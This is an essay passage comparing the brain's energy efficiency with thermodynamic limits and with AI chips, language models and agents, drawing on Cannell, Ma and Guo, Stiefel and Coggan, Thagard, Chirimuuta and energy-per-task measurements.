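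Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel held a small contest, offering $250 for checking Cannell's technical claims, and the discussion drew more than a hundred detailed comments. In July 2023 he named Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes as the winners, and each received $150, part of which Cannell paid. Gietelink Oldenziel judged how much each person had added to the debate and did not decide who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but he wrote that the contest had made him "much more skeptical". He now thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

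### Size, speed and cooling

Cannell's estimate of one order of magnitude applies only to a machine of the brain's size. A smaller machine would have shorter wires, which use less energy, and he thinks the brain is probably about 10 times wider than it needs to be, and at most 100 times. If the machine can be any size, he puts the brain within "a few" orders of magnitude of the limit.

Cannell argues that heat prevents the brain from shrinking much, because a smaller brain has less surface to cool it. If it could lose heat only by radiation, a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post objected that blood carries heat out of the brain, so the formula for radiation doesn't apply. Halving a machine's width halves the heat from its wires and cuts its surface to a quarter, but the heat has half as far to travel. By the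 standard law of heat conduction, these effects cancel and the smaller machine runs no hotter. The commenter wasn't sure this would work in practice, and Cannell doubted it because a given flow of coolant can carry away only so much heat.

A faster machine also needs more power. In Cannell's model, each operation uses the same energy at any speed, so a brain-like machine that needs 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second would need 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. The brain uses so little power partly because it is slow, and a fair comparison has to hold both speed and size constant.

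### A claim of 1.26 times the Landauer bound

Ma and Guo (2025) make a much stronger claim in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, where they calculate that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum, an efficiency of 79%. *National Science Review* later published the work under a new title with the same main figures, according to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*.

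The last step of the calculation is simple. Ma and Guo credit the brain with 6.24×10^18 operations per second and assume that each one erases two 64-bit numbers, or 128 bits:

6.24×10^18 × 128 × 2.97×10^-21 J ≈ 2.37 W

They take the brain's actual power for computing and communication to be about 3 watts, citing Lennie, and divide it by 2.37. The arithmetic is correct, but 6.24×10^18 is more than 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

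That number comes from an estimate of the brain's memory. Ma and Guo suppose that the brain can store 7.48×10^18 bytes and that it works through all of them every 50 milliseconds. They count one operation for every three 64-bit numbers, two for the inputs and one for the output:

7.48×10^18 × 8 bits ÷ (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 s) ≈ 6.2×10^18 operations per second

To get such a large memory, they assume that neurons store information in the timing of electrical activity down to the Planck time, 5.4×10^-44 seconds, which they call the physical limit of time. A neuron's membrane responds over about 20 milliseconds. Dividing this period into Planck times gives enough distinct moments to encode 138 bits, whereas dividing it into milliseconds gives enough for about 4 bits. Nobody has shown that neurons can use timing anywhere near as fine as the Planck time.

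The memory estimate also assumes that groups of five neurons form larger groups, which form still larger ones, with extra storage at each level. Ma and Guo call this their "aggressive" estimate. Their conservative estimate leaves out the nesting but keeps the Planck time, and gives 8.24×10^15 bytes. Using that figure in the same calculation lowers the Landauer minimum to 2.6 milliwatts, so the brain's 3 watts would be about 1,150 times the minimum.

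The calculation also wrongly treats using a memory as erasing it. At 128 bits per operation, the brain would erase the equivalent of its entire memory 13 times a second. A brain that kept its memories would erase far less, so the minimum energy it needs would be even lower.

Ma and Guo also estimate the number of operations from spikes and get 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 per second, assuming that all 86 billion neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. But they take their figure of 3 watts from Lennie, whose energy budget allows an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. With Lennie's rate, their method gives about 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, and 3 watts is roughly 60,000 to 600,000 times the minimum. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within that range.

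The ratio of 1.26 depends on the assumptions about memory in Ma and Guo's model of how the brain stores information. Their result is therefore poor support for the model, although they present it as support. If the memory estimate were just 30% higher, the same calculation would put the brain's energy use below the Landauer bound.

### Which limit the brain is close to

The estimates are easier to compare if we separate thermodynamic limits, which apply to any device that the laws of physics allow, from engineering limits, which apply to only one kind of device. For example, Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates the highest FLOP/J that CMOS, the standard technology for computer chips, could reach. It adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for sending data through wires. This is an engineering limit, so a new kind of computer that doesn't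 use CMOS could exceed it.

| Estimate | Energy used ÷ limit | Kind of limit | Work credited to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Calvert | about 10^8 | Thermodynamic | Each neuron's computation between spikes |
| Yudkowsky | about 5×10^5 | Thermodynamic | Equivalent to about 10 bit erasures per spike through a synapse |
| *Brain Efficiency* | about 10 | Engineering | An 8-bit multiplication per spike through a synapse |
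| Ma and Guo | 1.26 | Thermodynamic | 6.24×10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers |

Yudkowsky and Cannell could both be roughly right, because they use different limits. Cannell disagrees, arguing that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional machines because he blamed ion pumping for the brain's inefficiency, which would be irrelevant when comparing the brain with a superconducting or optical computer. But Yudkowsky wrote "thermodynamic limit", and by that standard his estimate is reasonable. Cannell has since agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when describing his own claim.

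The brain is very unlikely to be close to the thermodynamic limit. Riedel told Open Philanthropy the same, and gave the example of the signal that makes a leg kick. The nerves use far more energy than the Landauer bound requires for the few bits that specify the movement. Riedel thinks this is partly because a nerve is a large system with many moving parts and needs redundancy to work reliably.

A narrower version of Cannell's claim is still plausible. Suppose a conventional machine had the brain's size and speed and performed an 8-bit multiplication for every spike through a synapse. It would probably need at least a hundredth of the brain's power, and perhaps a tenth. The synapse part of this estimate is well grounded in the random variation of small currents, provided the machine is analog and needs 8 bits. The wiring part depends on what evolution and engineers have managed so far, and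 a better switch could change it.

Cannell is also right that a machine could not do the brain's work on a millionth of its power without a radically different design. It would have 10^-5 watts for 10^15 synaptic operations per second, or 10^-20 joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase about three bits, so almost all of the machine's computation would have to be reversible.

None of this undermines premise 3, which concerns what physics allows, or premise 4, which requires only that machines can do the brain's work without using vastly more energy. If Cannell is right, conventional machines that work like the brain can't use *much less* energy than it does, but they may still be able to match its efficiency.

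People also call the brain efficient because it uses less energy than today's AI. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, say that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models use. That could be true even if the brain used a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

### Efficient hardware and efficient methods

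All these estimates are of the energy needed to perform the brain's operations, so they don't show whether thinking requires that many operations. Suppose a chip sorts a million numbers by comparing every possible pair, which takes about 5×10^11 comparisons. A good sorting method takes about 2×10^7. Even if the chip used the least energy physically possible for each comparison, it would use about 25,000 times as much energy as an equally efficient chip with the better method. Similarly, the brain could waste almost no energy on each synaptic operation and still perform far more of them than necessary.

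Cannell believes the brain's methods are efficient too. He argues that the same evolutionary process shaped both the brain's cells and its way of learning, and that artificial networks have succeeded by working in a similar way, as he predicted. But he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than his case about hardware. One critic in the discussion of DaemonicSigil's post replied that the argument gives no general reason why better reasoning software couldn't exist.

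Another commenter said that people's cognitive abilities seem to vary much more than the energy efficiency of their brains. Cannell answered that small differences in hardware combine with large differences in experience, so comparing two people is like comparing two AI systems trained on different data. Even if Cannell is right, brains that use about the same power can differ greatly in what they achieve, depending on what they have learned.

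## The brain compared with present AI chips

A leading AI chip of late 2026 draws about 100 times as much power as a brain, but it may also do more work, so it isn't necessarily less efficient. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, present chips can do the arithmetic on less than 20 watts, but if it takes 10^17, they need at least 10 kilowatts. Fetching the data for that arithmetic can use far more energy than the arithmetic itself.

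### Operations per joule

Chipmakers quote several speeds for the same accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU) because arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster but less exact. According to NVIDIA's specifications, one Rubin chip performs 3.3×10^13 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, the usual format for scientific simulation, and 1.75×10^16 on 8-bit numbers, about 530 times as many. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for modeling synapses, so the 8-bit speed is the best one to compare with the brain.

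NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which gives 2.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. Sharma puts the chip alone at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. AMD released a rival chip, the MI455X, in July 2026. Its specifications don't list a wattage, but AlgeriaTech reports that a full rack draws close to 245 kilowatts. With 72 chips in a rack, that is 3.4 kilowatts each, not counting the building's cooling.

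| Precision | Rubin, peak FLOP/s | Rubin, FLOP/J | MI455X, peak FLOP/s | MI455X, FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4×10^15 | 1.6×10^12 | 5×10^15 | 1.5×10^12 |
| 8-bit | 1.75×10^16 | 7×10^12 | 2×10^16 | 5.9×10^12 |
| 4-bit | 3.5×10^16 | 1.4×10^13 | 4×10^16 | 1.2×10^13 |

These are "dense" speeds, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* confirms this for AMD's 4-bit figure. Chipmakers also advertise higher "sparse" speeds, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Counting those doubles the MI455X's 16-bit speed.

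They are also peak speeds, which a chip reaches only when all its arithmetic units are busy. Real programs run well below the peak because chips spend time waiting for data. Memory, networks and cooling also use energy. Sharma allows for this with a rounded estimate of 10^12 FLOP/J for AI work in 2026, about a seventh of Rubin's 8-bit peak. Scientific supercomputers are even less efficient. El Capitan, at a US national laboratory, sustains 5.9×10^10 FLOP/J on 64-bit numbers, so taking it as typical would overstate the energy AI needs by a factor of 17.

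The next table compares the brain with a chip running at 10^13 FLOP/J, roughly the peak for low-precision numbers, and with one running at Sharma's sustained efficiency. The second column gives the efficiency a machine would need to match the brain on 20 watts. The wattages are the power each chip would need to do the same arithmetic.

| Enough to match the brain | Efficiency needed on 20 W | Chip at peak (10^13 FLOP/J) | Chip sustained (10^12 FLOP/J) |
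|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5×10^11 FLOP/J | 20 times ahead of the brain (1 W) | 2 times ahead (10 W) |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5×10^13 FLOP/J | 5 times behind (100 W) | 50 times behind (1 kW) |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5×10^15 FLOP/J | 500 times behind (10 kW) | 5,000 times behind (100 kW) |

Using the chip's sustained figure instead of its peak changes the result tenfold, while using the highest brain estimate instead of the lowest changes it 10,000-fold. Sharma concludes that the brain is still roughly 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI hardware, but considers only brain estimates from 10^15 to 10^17. Better chip measurements can't settle which is more efficient, because most of the uncertainty is about the brain.

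### Why arithmetic is not enough

A synapse stores its own strength and applies it in place when a spike arrives. An accelerator keeps the strengths of a network's connections, called weights, in separate memory and has to move them to the arithmetic units each time it uses them. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading all the memory once takes 15 milliseconds.

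This limits how fast the chip can run a single copy of a network. Suppose the weights fill the memory and each takes one byte. In a simple network, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a total, so it performs two operations for every byte it reads. At 19.2 terabytes per second, Rubin can then perform only about 3.8×10^13 operations per second, or 0.2% of its 8-bit peak. If it still drew 2.5 kilowatts, its efficiency would be 1.5×10^10 FLOP/J, less than 1/3,000 of the brain's if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts. The true gap would be somewhat smaller, because idle arithmetic units use less power.

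Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once. The chip reads a weight and applies it to hundreds of conversations before reading the next one. Rubin would have to use each weight for about 450 copies of the network at once to keep its 8-bit arithmetic units busy. A brain is efficient while running only one copy of itself.

In its technical paper on the MI455X, AMD says that memory capacity, bandwidth and data movement increasingly limit AI programs, more than arithmetic does. The chip has four times the previous model's peak speed on 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, but only 2.9 times its memory bandwidth and 1.5 times its memory capacity. It can also send the data from one memory read to several processors at once, since many of them need the same weights.

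### A brain-sized network on a thousand GPUs

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell assumed that the brain has 2×10^14 synapses storing about five bits each, or 10^15 bits (125 terabytes) in total. He estimated that one GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic to run a network of that size at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs. Together they could run about 1,000 copies of it, all using the same weights, at roughly 1 kilowatt per copy.

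Running a single copy would waste nearly all of that arithmetic, and the data would still have to move. Cannell put the distance from a GPU to its memory at about 3 centimetres and calculated that reading 10^15 bits over it takes almost 3 kilojoules. At 100 steps per second, that comes to 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps its weights in place and sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, with about one output for every 10,000 weights.

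The same 125 terabytes fit on about 434 of the Rubin chips of late 2026, or six racks. On the MI455X, which has 432 gigabytes of memory, they fit on about 290 chips, or four racks. The Rubin version would draw about 1.1 megawatts and, at Sharma's sustained efficiency, could run about 1,100 copies that need 10^15 FLOP/s each. Newer chips have more than halved the number of chips needed, but each copy still uses about 1 kilowatt. If the chips ran at their 8-bit peak, each copy would use about 140 watts.

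Even with 434 chips, the network could take at most 67 steps per second, compared with Cannell's 100, because each chip needs 15 milliseconds to read its share of the weights. Spreading the weights over more chips would shorten the reading time, but the chips would spend more time exchanging results.

Each copy also needs memory for its own current activity. Storing one byte for each of 10^11 neurons takes 100 gigabytes per copy, so 1,000 copies need another 100 terabytes. That raises the total to about 780 Rubin chips and the power to nearly 2 kilowatts per copy.

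The copies can share weights only while the weights stay the same. People's synapses change as they learn, and no two people have the same synapses. If every copy learned by changing all of its own weights, each would need its own 434 chips and 1.1 megawatts, about 54,000 times the brain's power. Copies that stored only small changes to a shared set of weights would need much less. The chips' disadvantage may therefore be modest when a thousand identical copies share weights, but enormous when a single machine keeps changing all of its weights.

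These estimates assume that the machine needs as many weights as the brain has synapses, which nobody has shown. Large language models have already reached a trillion weights, which at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes and fit on two Rubin chips. As with operations, the brain shows how much storage is enough for one design, but not how little another design could use.

A kilowatt is 50 times the brain's power, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, using that much power costs ten cents an hour. That is consistent with premise 4, which rules out only a cost vastly greater than the brain's. A machine that needed 1.1 megawatts for itself would cost about $110 an hour in electricity, which is more than most people earn.

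### The argument from brain simulation

Some neuroscientists conclude from simulations of brain tissue that no country could power a machine as capable as a person. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, used figures from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain at the level of cells and molecules. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours, about 30,000 times as long as in a living brain.

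Scaling up by the number of neurons gives 2.7 megawatts for a mouse brain and 2.7 gigawatts for a human one. Stiefel and Coggan compared the second figure with 12 watts for a real human brain, then multiplied the ratio by 30,000 because the simulation ran so slowly. They concluded that the brain is 2.7×10^13 times as efficient as a computer. This ratio is *f* in what they call the Erasi equation, which estimates the power that an artificial superintelligence would need:

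E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the brain's 12 watts. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to exceed, and s is how many times over. They set s to 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. For G, they used 8 billion, since people achieve most things in groups, and also tried a more lenient value of 1:

all of humanity: 12 × 2.7×10^13 × 8×10^9 × 3 ≈ 7.8×10^24 W

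one person: 12 × 2.7×10^13 × 1 × 3 ≈ 9.7×10^14 W

US power stations could generate about 1.2×10^12 watts in 2022, so even the lenient version needs 800 times as much. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the conclusion in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, writing that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the US produces in a year.

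Stiefel and Coggan's value for *f*, 9×10^8, is four times too high, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25×10^8. Correcting the error doesn't change the conclusion, since simulating one human brain in real time would still take 81 terawatts, nearly 70 times US generating capacity.

The larger problem is that *f* measures what it takes to emulate the brain, that is, to reproduce its own mechanisms, while premise 4 concerns what it takes to do the same work by any means. At the simulation's rated speed, a human-sized version running in real time would need about 4.4×10^23 FLOP/s. That is more than four million times the top of Carlsmith's range and about 60 times the cap he derived from the Landauer bound.

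This emulation needs 81 billion times as much power as a machine that matches the brain with 10^15 FLOP/s on 1 kilowatt. A factor of about 185 comes from Blue Brain's hardware, which performed only 5.4×10^9 FLOP/J. The remaining factor of about 440 million comes from the emulation's extra operations, most of which reproduce biological detail.

Applying the same method in reverse shows how misleading it can be. Suppose a person takes five minutes to multiply two seven-digit numbers on paper. The brain uses 6,000 joules in that time. Rubin does a 32-bit multiplication, which is about as precise, for 2×10^-11 joules. By this measure, the chip is about 300 trillion times as efficient as the brain. Brains and chips are both very inefficient at imitating each other, but that is weak evidence of how much energy either needs for a task that both can do in their own way.

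Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They count a machine as equal in intelligence only if its computations are as complex as the brain's, and they rule out clever programs as shortcuts. This definition assumes the point in dispute. A machine that did all of a person's work with a thousandth of the computation would not count as equally intelligent under their definition, but it would still satisfy premise 4.

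They also allow that leaving out precise biological detail might make a machine 1,000 times as efficient, but say that this would not solve the energy problem. By their figures, it would reduce the power needed to outdo one person to 9.7×10^11 watts, slightly less than US capacity. They restrict their conclusion to present computer designs, as Krauss did in his earlier energy argument. Sandberg replied to Krauss in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that few AI developers, if any, think they have to keep using those designs.

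The equation is still useful with other inputs, and Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to try them. If matching one brain takes 1 kilowatt, a machine three times as capable as one person needs 3 kilowatts. A machine three times as capable as all 8 billion people needs 24 terawatts, somewhat more than the 20 terawatts humanity now uses for everything. Energy could therefore limit how much machine thinking the world can support, even if a single machine needs only a few kilowatts.

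### Whether the material matters

Many philosophers hold that minds are substrate-independent, meaning that a mind could run on any material able to carry out the right processes. In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that this view is false. He reasoned that real information processing takes energy, and that the energy it takes depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material too. Thagard acknowledges that this isn't a strict deduction. By "depends on" he means that changing one thing causes important changes in the other, and he claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

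One argument Thagard criticises relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which says that an idealised computer can carry out any effective computation. The thesis doesn't account for time, space or energy, so it can't show that a computation is practical on a given machine. His example is a neural network made of toilet paper, which would be too slow, fragile and energy-intensive to be useful.

Thagard also objects to a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips one by one, until the whole brain is electronic and still behaves as before. He argues that the chips would be too large to fit among the neurons, run on a different time scale and need a different energy supply. These are serious obstacles to replacing parts of a living brain, but they don't apply to a separate machine in a data centre.

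Thagard's evidence from computing supports a weaker conclusion than he suggests. He cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers. That is about 160,000 times less than the corrected figure from Blue Brain, which shows how much the power needed for emulation depends on the detail included. He contrasts ordinary computers with neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of neurons and synapses. IBM's TrueNorth, for example, has a million artificial neurons and performs 46 billion synaptic operations per second for each watt it uses. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support about 9×10^11 synaptic operations per second, roughly a tenth of the low-end estimate for spikes through synapses in the brain. TrueNorth is made of silicon, as ordinary computers are, so any energy saving comes from its design.

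The argument does bear on premise 4, because even if a computer could run a mind in principle, it might need an impractical amount of energy to do so. But Thagard doesn't estimate how much more energy a silicon mind would need, and he says explicitly that his argument doesn't make AI impossible. Needing 50 times as much energy and needing a trillion times as much would both count as dependence on the material, but only the second would clearly refute premise 4.

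In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta turns Thagard's point into a claim about feasibility. She calls a system practically medium-independent if some formal description of it is feasible to run on a fundamentally different material and accounts for everything we have observed the system do. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run on other materials, but they reproduce only some of what brain tissue does. A description that included the brain's chemical signals might account for everything observed, but Chirimuuta thinks it would take far too many resources to run.

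Chirimuuta expects the brain to depend on its material because evolution had to save energy. She gives the example of an arm used for signalling. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm conveys one bit. If its exact angle counts, it conveys much more, but the code then relies on how arms move and is harder to transfer to another object. She argues that evolution could not leave useful properties of cells unused. If the fine chemical details of neurons made no difference to thinking, the brain would be wasting much of its capacity to carry information.

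Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how much of this detail matters, and cites a highly simplified model of the cortex that performed surprisingly well. Some of the brain's complexity may only compensate for unreliable cells. Chips have physical advantages that AI programs use, such as switching about a million times faster than neurons, and Chirimuuta notes that today's AI may likewise depend on specialised hardware. The brain's excellent use of living cells doesn't show that they are the most efficient material for every kind of thinking.

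Chirimuuta's second condition is also stricter than premise 4, because it requires everything that brain tissue can do, while premise 4 requires only work of the same quality. A machine could write good software without reproducing synaptic chemistry. Her argument would count against premise 4 if some human abilities could not be matched without that chemistry. For those abilities, the power needed might be closer to Stiefel and Coggan's terawatts than to a kilowatt.

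## What working AI systems add to the evidence

AI models can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, and we can count the operations they use, whereas we have to estimate the brain's from spikes and synapses. If a model completes a task with a known amount of compute, that amount is enough for the task, however much computation neurons turn out to do. But for abilities that people have and AI models lack, the brain is still the only example.

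### Counting a model's operations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies its weights, also called parameters, by numbers that represent the text so far, and adds up the results. That takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Most large models now use a small share of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward compute. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of a model the Chinese company released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 groups called experts. The model uses 16 experts for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active.

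A model with 10^11 active parameters needs 2×10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens per second, it uses 2×10^13 FLOP/s. This is twice the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and a fiftieth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks would probably be enough.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1×10^13 |
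| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4×10^12 |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 4.6×10^12 |

The DeepSeek figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The smallest model in the table is still capable. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), it came close to the closed models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on a test of using software tools.

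Real speeds vary. DeepLearning.AI's *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* gives 62 tokens per second for Kimi K3, or about 1.3×10^13 FLOP/s. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the rule underestimates the compute needed for long documents.

### Long reasoning and many agents

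Operators can choose how fast a model runs, so total operations per task is a better measure than FLOP/s. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If Kimi K3 wrote 50,000 tokens to solve a problem, it would use about 10^16 FLOP. A brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s would take 10 seconds to do that much computation, and one that performs 10^13 FLOP/s would take about 17 minutes.

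Reasoning increases energy use per problem mainly because it produces more tokens. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) notes that a thinking mode uses more energy per problem but about the same per token. Reading input also takes compute. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens at once, and processing them takes at least 2×10^17 FLOP, which is what a brain does in about three and a half minutes if it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s.

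An agent works through a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and calling a model again after each step. *AgentStop* (2026) measured small agents that run on consumer devices. A coding task could take up to 60 model calls and ten minutes. A failed coding attempt used about 3 watt-hours, nearly nine times as much as a failed attempt to answer a question by searching the web. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that energy use generally rises with the complexity of the agent set-up.

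Running many agents at once can bring total compute to the brain's range or beyond. About 50 copies of Kimi K3, each running at 100 tokens per second, use 10^15 FLOP/s, and about 5,000 use 10^17. But 5,000 agents working on one problem should be compared with a large organisation rather than with one person.

### Joules per word

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) calculates the energy people and language models use per word. (A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, is the multiplication and addition a model performs for each parameter.) People in conversation mostly speak between 100 and 300 words per minute, with a median of about 200. Since the brain runs on 20 watts, the median rate works out to 6 joules per word, or 3 joules per token if a word averages two tokens.

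Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public benchmarks of 12 language models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips, and found that the models used significantly less energy per word. At 200 words per minute, Kimi K3 would need 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the range for the brain.

The comparison counts all of the brain's power, because a brain can't switch off functions such as sight, but it counts only the GPUs' energy for the machines. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, multiplies GPU-only figures by 1.72 to include the rest of the server and the cooling.

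Simon Couch estimated the energy used by his own coding agents, and his result is less favourable to the machines. Bahi reports it as 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, which is 7 joules per token or 14 per word, more than twice the brain's figure. By Sharma's estimate of 10^12 FLOP/J for chips in real use, the arithmetic for a Kimi K3 token would take only about 0.2 joules. Couch's models may be larger and their chips older, but the energy used to move weights probably explains part of the difference.

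The brain also uses less energy per word in speech than in harder tasks. Someone who takes an hour to write a careful 500-word page uses 144 joules of brain energy per word, 24 times as much as in conversation. The extra thinking time corresponds to a reasoning model's hidden tokens, so counting only finished words misses much of the work done by both the person and the model.

The machines' efficiency also depends on batching, or serving many requests at once. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

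energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

The energy per request is m + k/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights, and m is the energy that each request adds. With one request, this is m + k, and with a very large batch it falls towards m. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that a batch of 64 gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as a single request. If the formula holds, loading the weights takes about 12 to 28 times as much energy as each request adds.

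Olin-Ammentorp concludes that AI can now compete with the brain on energy per token and per operation, but only in a data centre serving many users at once. A brain needs no batching, responds quickly and learns as it goes. It may also store far more. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses can store 59 to 590 terabytes, while the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each.

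### Energy per task

Google has published the most complete measurement of a working AI service's energy use. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds. This figure covers the accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines held in reserve, and cooling. Counting only active accelerators gave 0.10 watt-hours, or 18 seconds of brain time. Neither figure includes training, outside networks or the user's device.

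These numbers go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

Bahi collected 134 published energy estimates and adjusted each to cover the server and the building's overhead. Estimates for a short chat answer vary by a factor of 100, but five estimates for ordinary production systems agree to within a factor of 1.8. The table gives his reference values and how long the same energy could power a brain or a whole body.

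| Task | Energy and range | A 20 W brain could run for | A 100 W body could run for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to an agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh (1,200–5,900) | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

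The machine uses less energy than the person if the person would need longer than the time in the table. If a chat answer saves someone ten minutes of looking things up, the brain would have used 3.3 watt-hours in that time, about ten times as much as the machine. If an agent's task replaces eight hours of work, the agent and the brain use almost the same energy. If it replaces one hour, the agent uses 7.5 times as much as the brain, but only 1.5 times as much as the whole body.

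Running coding agents for a day uses close to the energy that the developer's body uses in 24 hours, about 2,400 watt-hours. Whether the agents are more efficient depends on how much work they finish, which the energy figure doesn't measure. Failed attempts also use energy, so a system that succeeds half the time uses about two attempts' worth of energy for each finished task.

The agent figures are the weakest in the table. They come from the logs of two people, and no provider discloses how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed and stored. One analyst assumed that rereading takes from 1% to 25% of the energy used for new text. Two estimates for a single coding session are 41 and 600 watt-hours. The energy used for reasoning is also uncertain. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for one long GPT-5 prompt, about 100 times the figure for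 a short chat answer.

Even so, none of these figures is close to the terawatts that Stiefel and Coggan calculated from brain simulations. On the tasks that AI models can do, machines and brains use amounts of energy within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and either can use less. This directly supports premise 4 for those tasks.

### Accuracy per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* measures efficiency by dividing a model's accuracy by the average power its accelerator draws. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models small enough to run on local hardware, using about a million chat and reasoning questions. The best combination of model and hardware from 2023 answered 23.2% of the questions successfully, while the best from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max, answered 71.3%.

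Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over those two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, and better hardware contributed a factor of 1.7 by cutting power from about 293 to 171 watts. Accuracy per *joule* rose more, by a factor of 18, because the newer hardware also produced answers faster.

Dividing accuracy by power alone would overstate the brain's advantage, because it ignores how long each answer takes. A person who answered every question correctly on 20 watts would score 0.05 per watt, 12 times as much as the best 2025 combination. But a machine that draws 171 watts uses less energy per answer than the brain if it is more than 8.5 times as fast, which it easily could be on a question that takes a person several minutes. The study also counts only the accelerator's power, and it tests single questions rather than long projects.

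### What AI models can do in late 2026

The most impressive results come from closed models. In October 2026, an internal Claude model working without human input found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. That month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

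AI models can also plan AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This ratio excludes the compute the model used to think of the experiments.

We can't count the compute behind these results, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the sizes of their leading models secret. Bahi also found no published energy measurements for the leading closed agent systems.

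Open models give some idea of the likely scale of closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. It is a version of Kimi K3 with more training and the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

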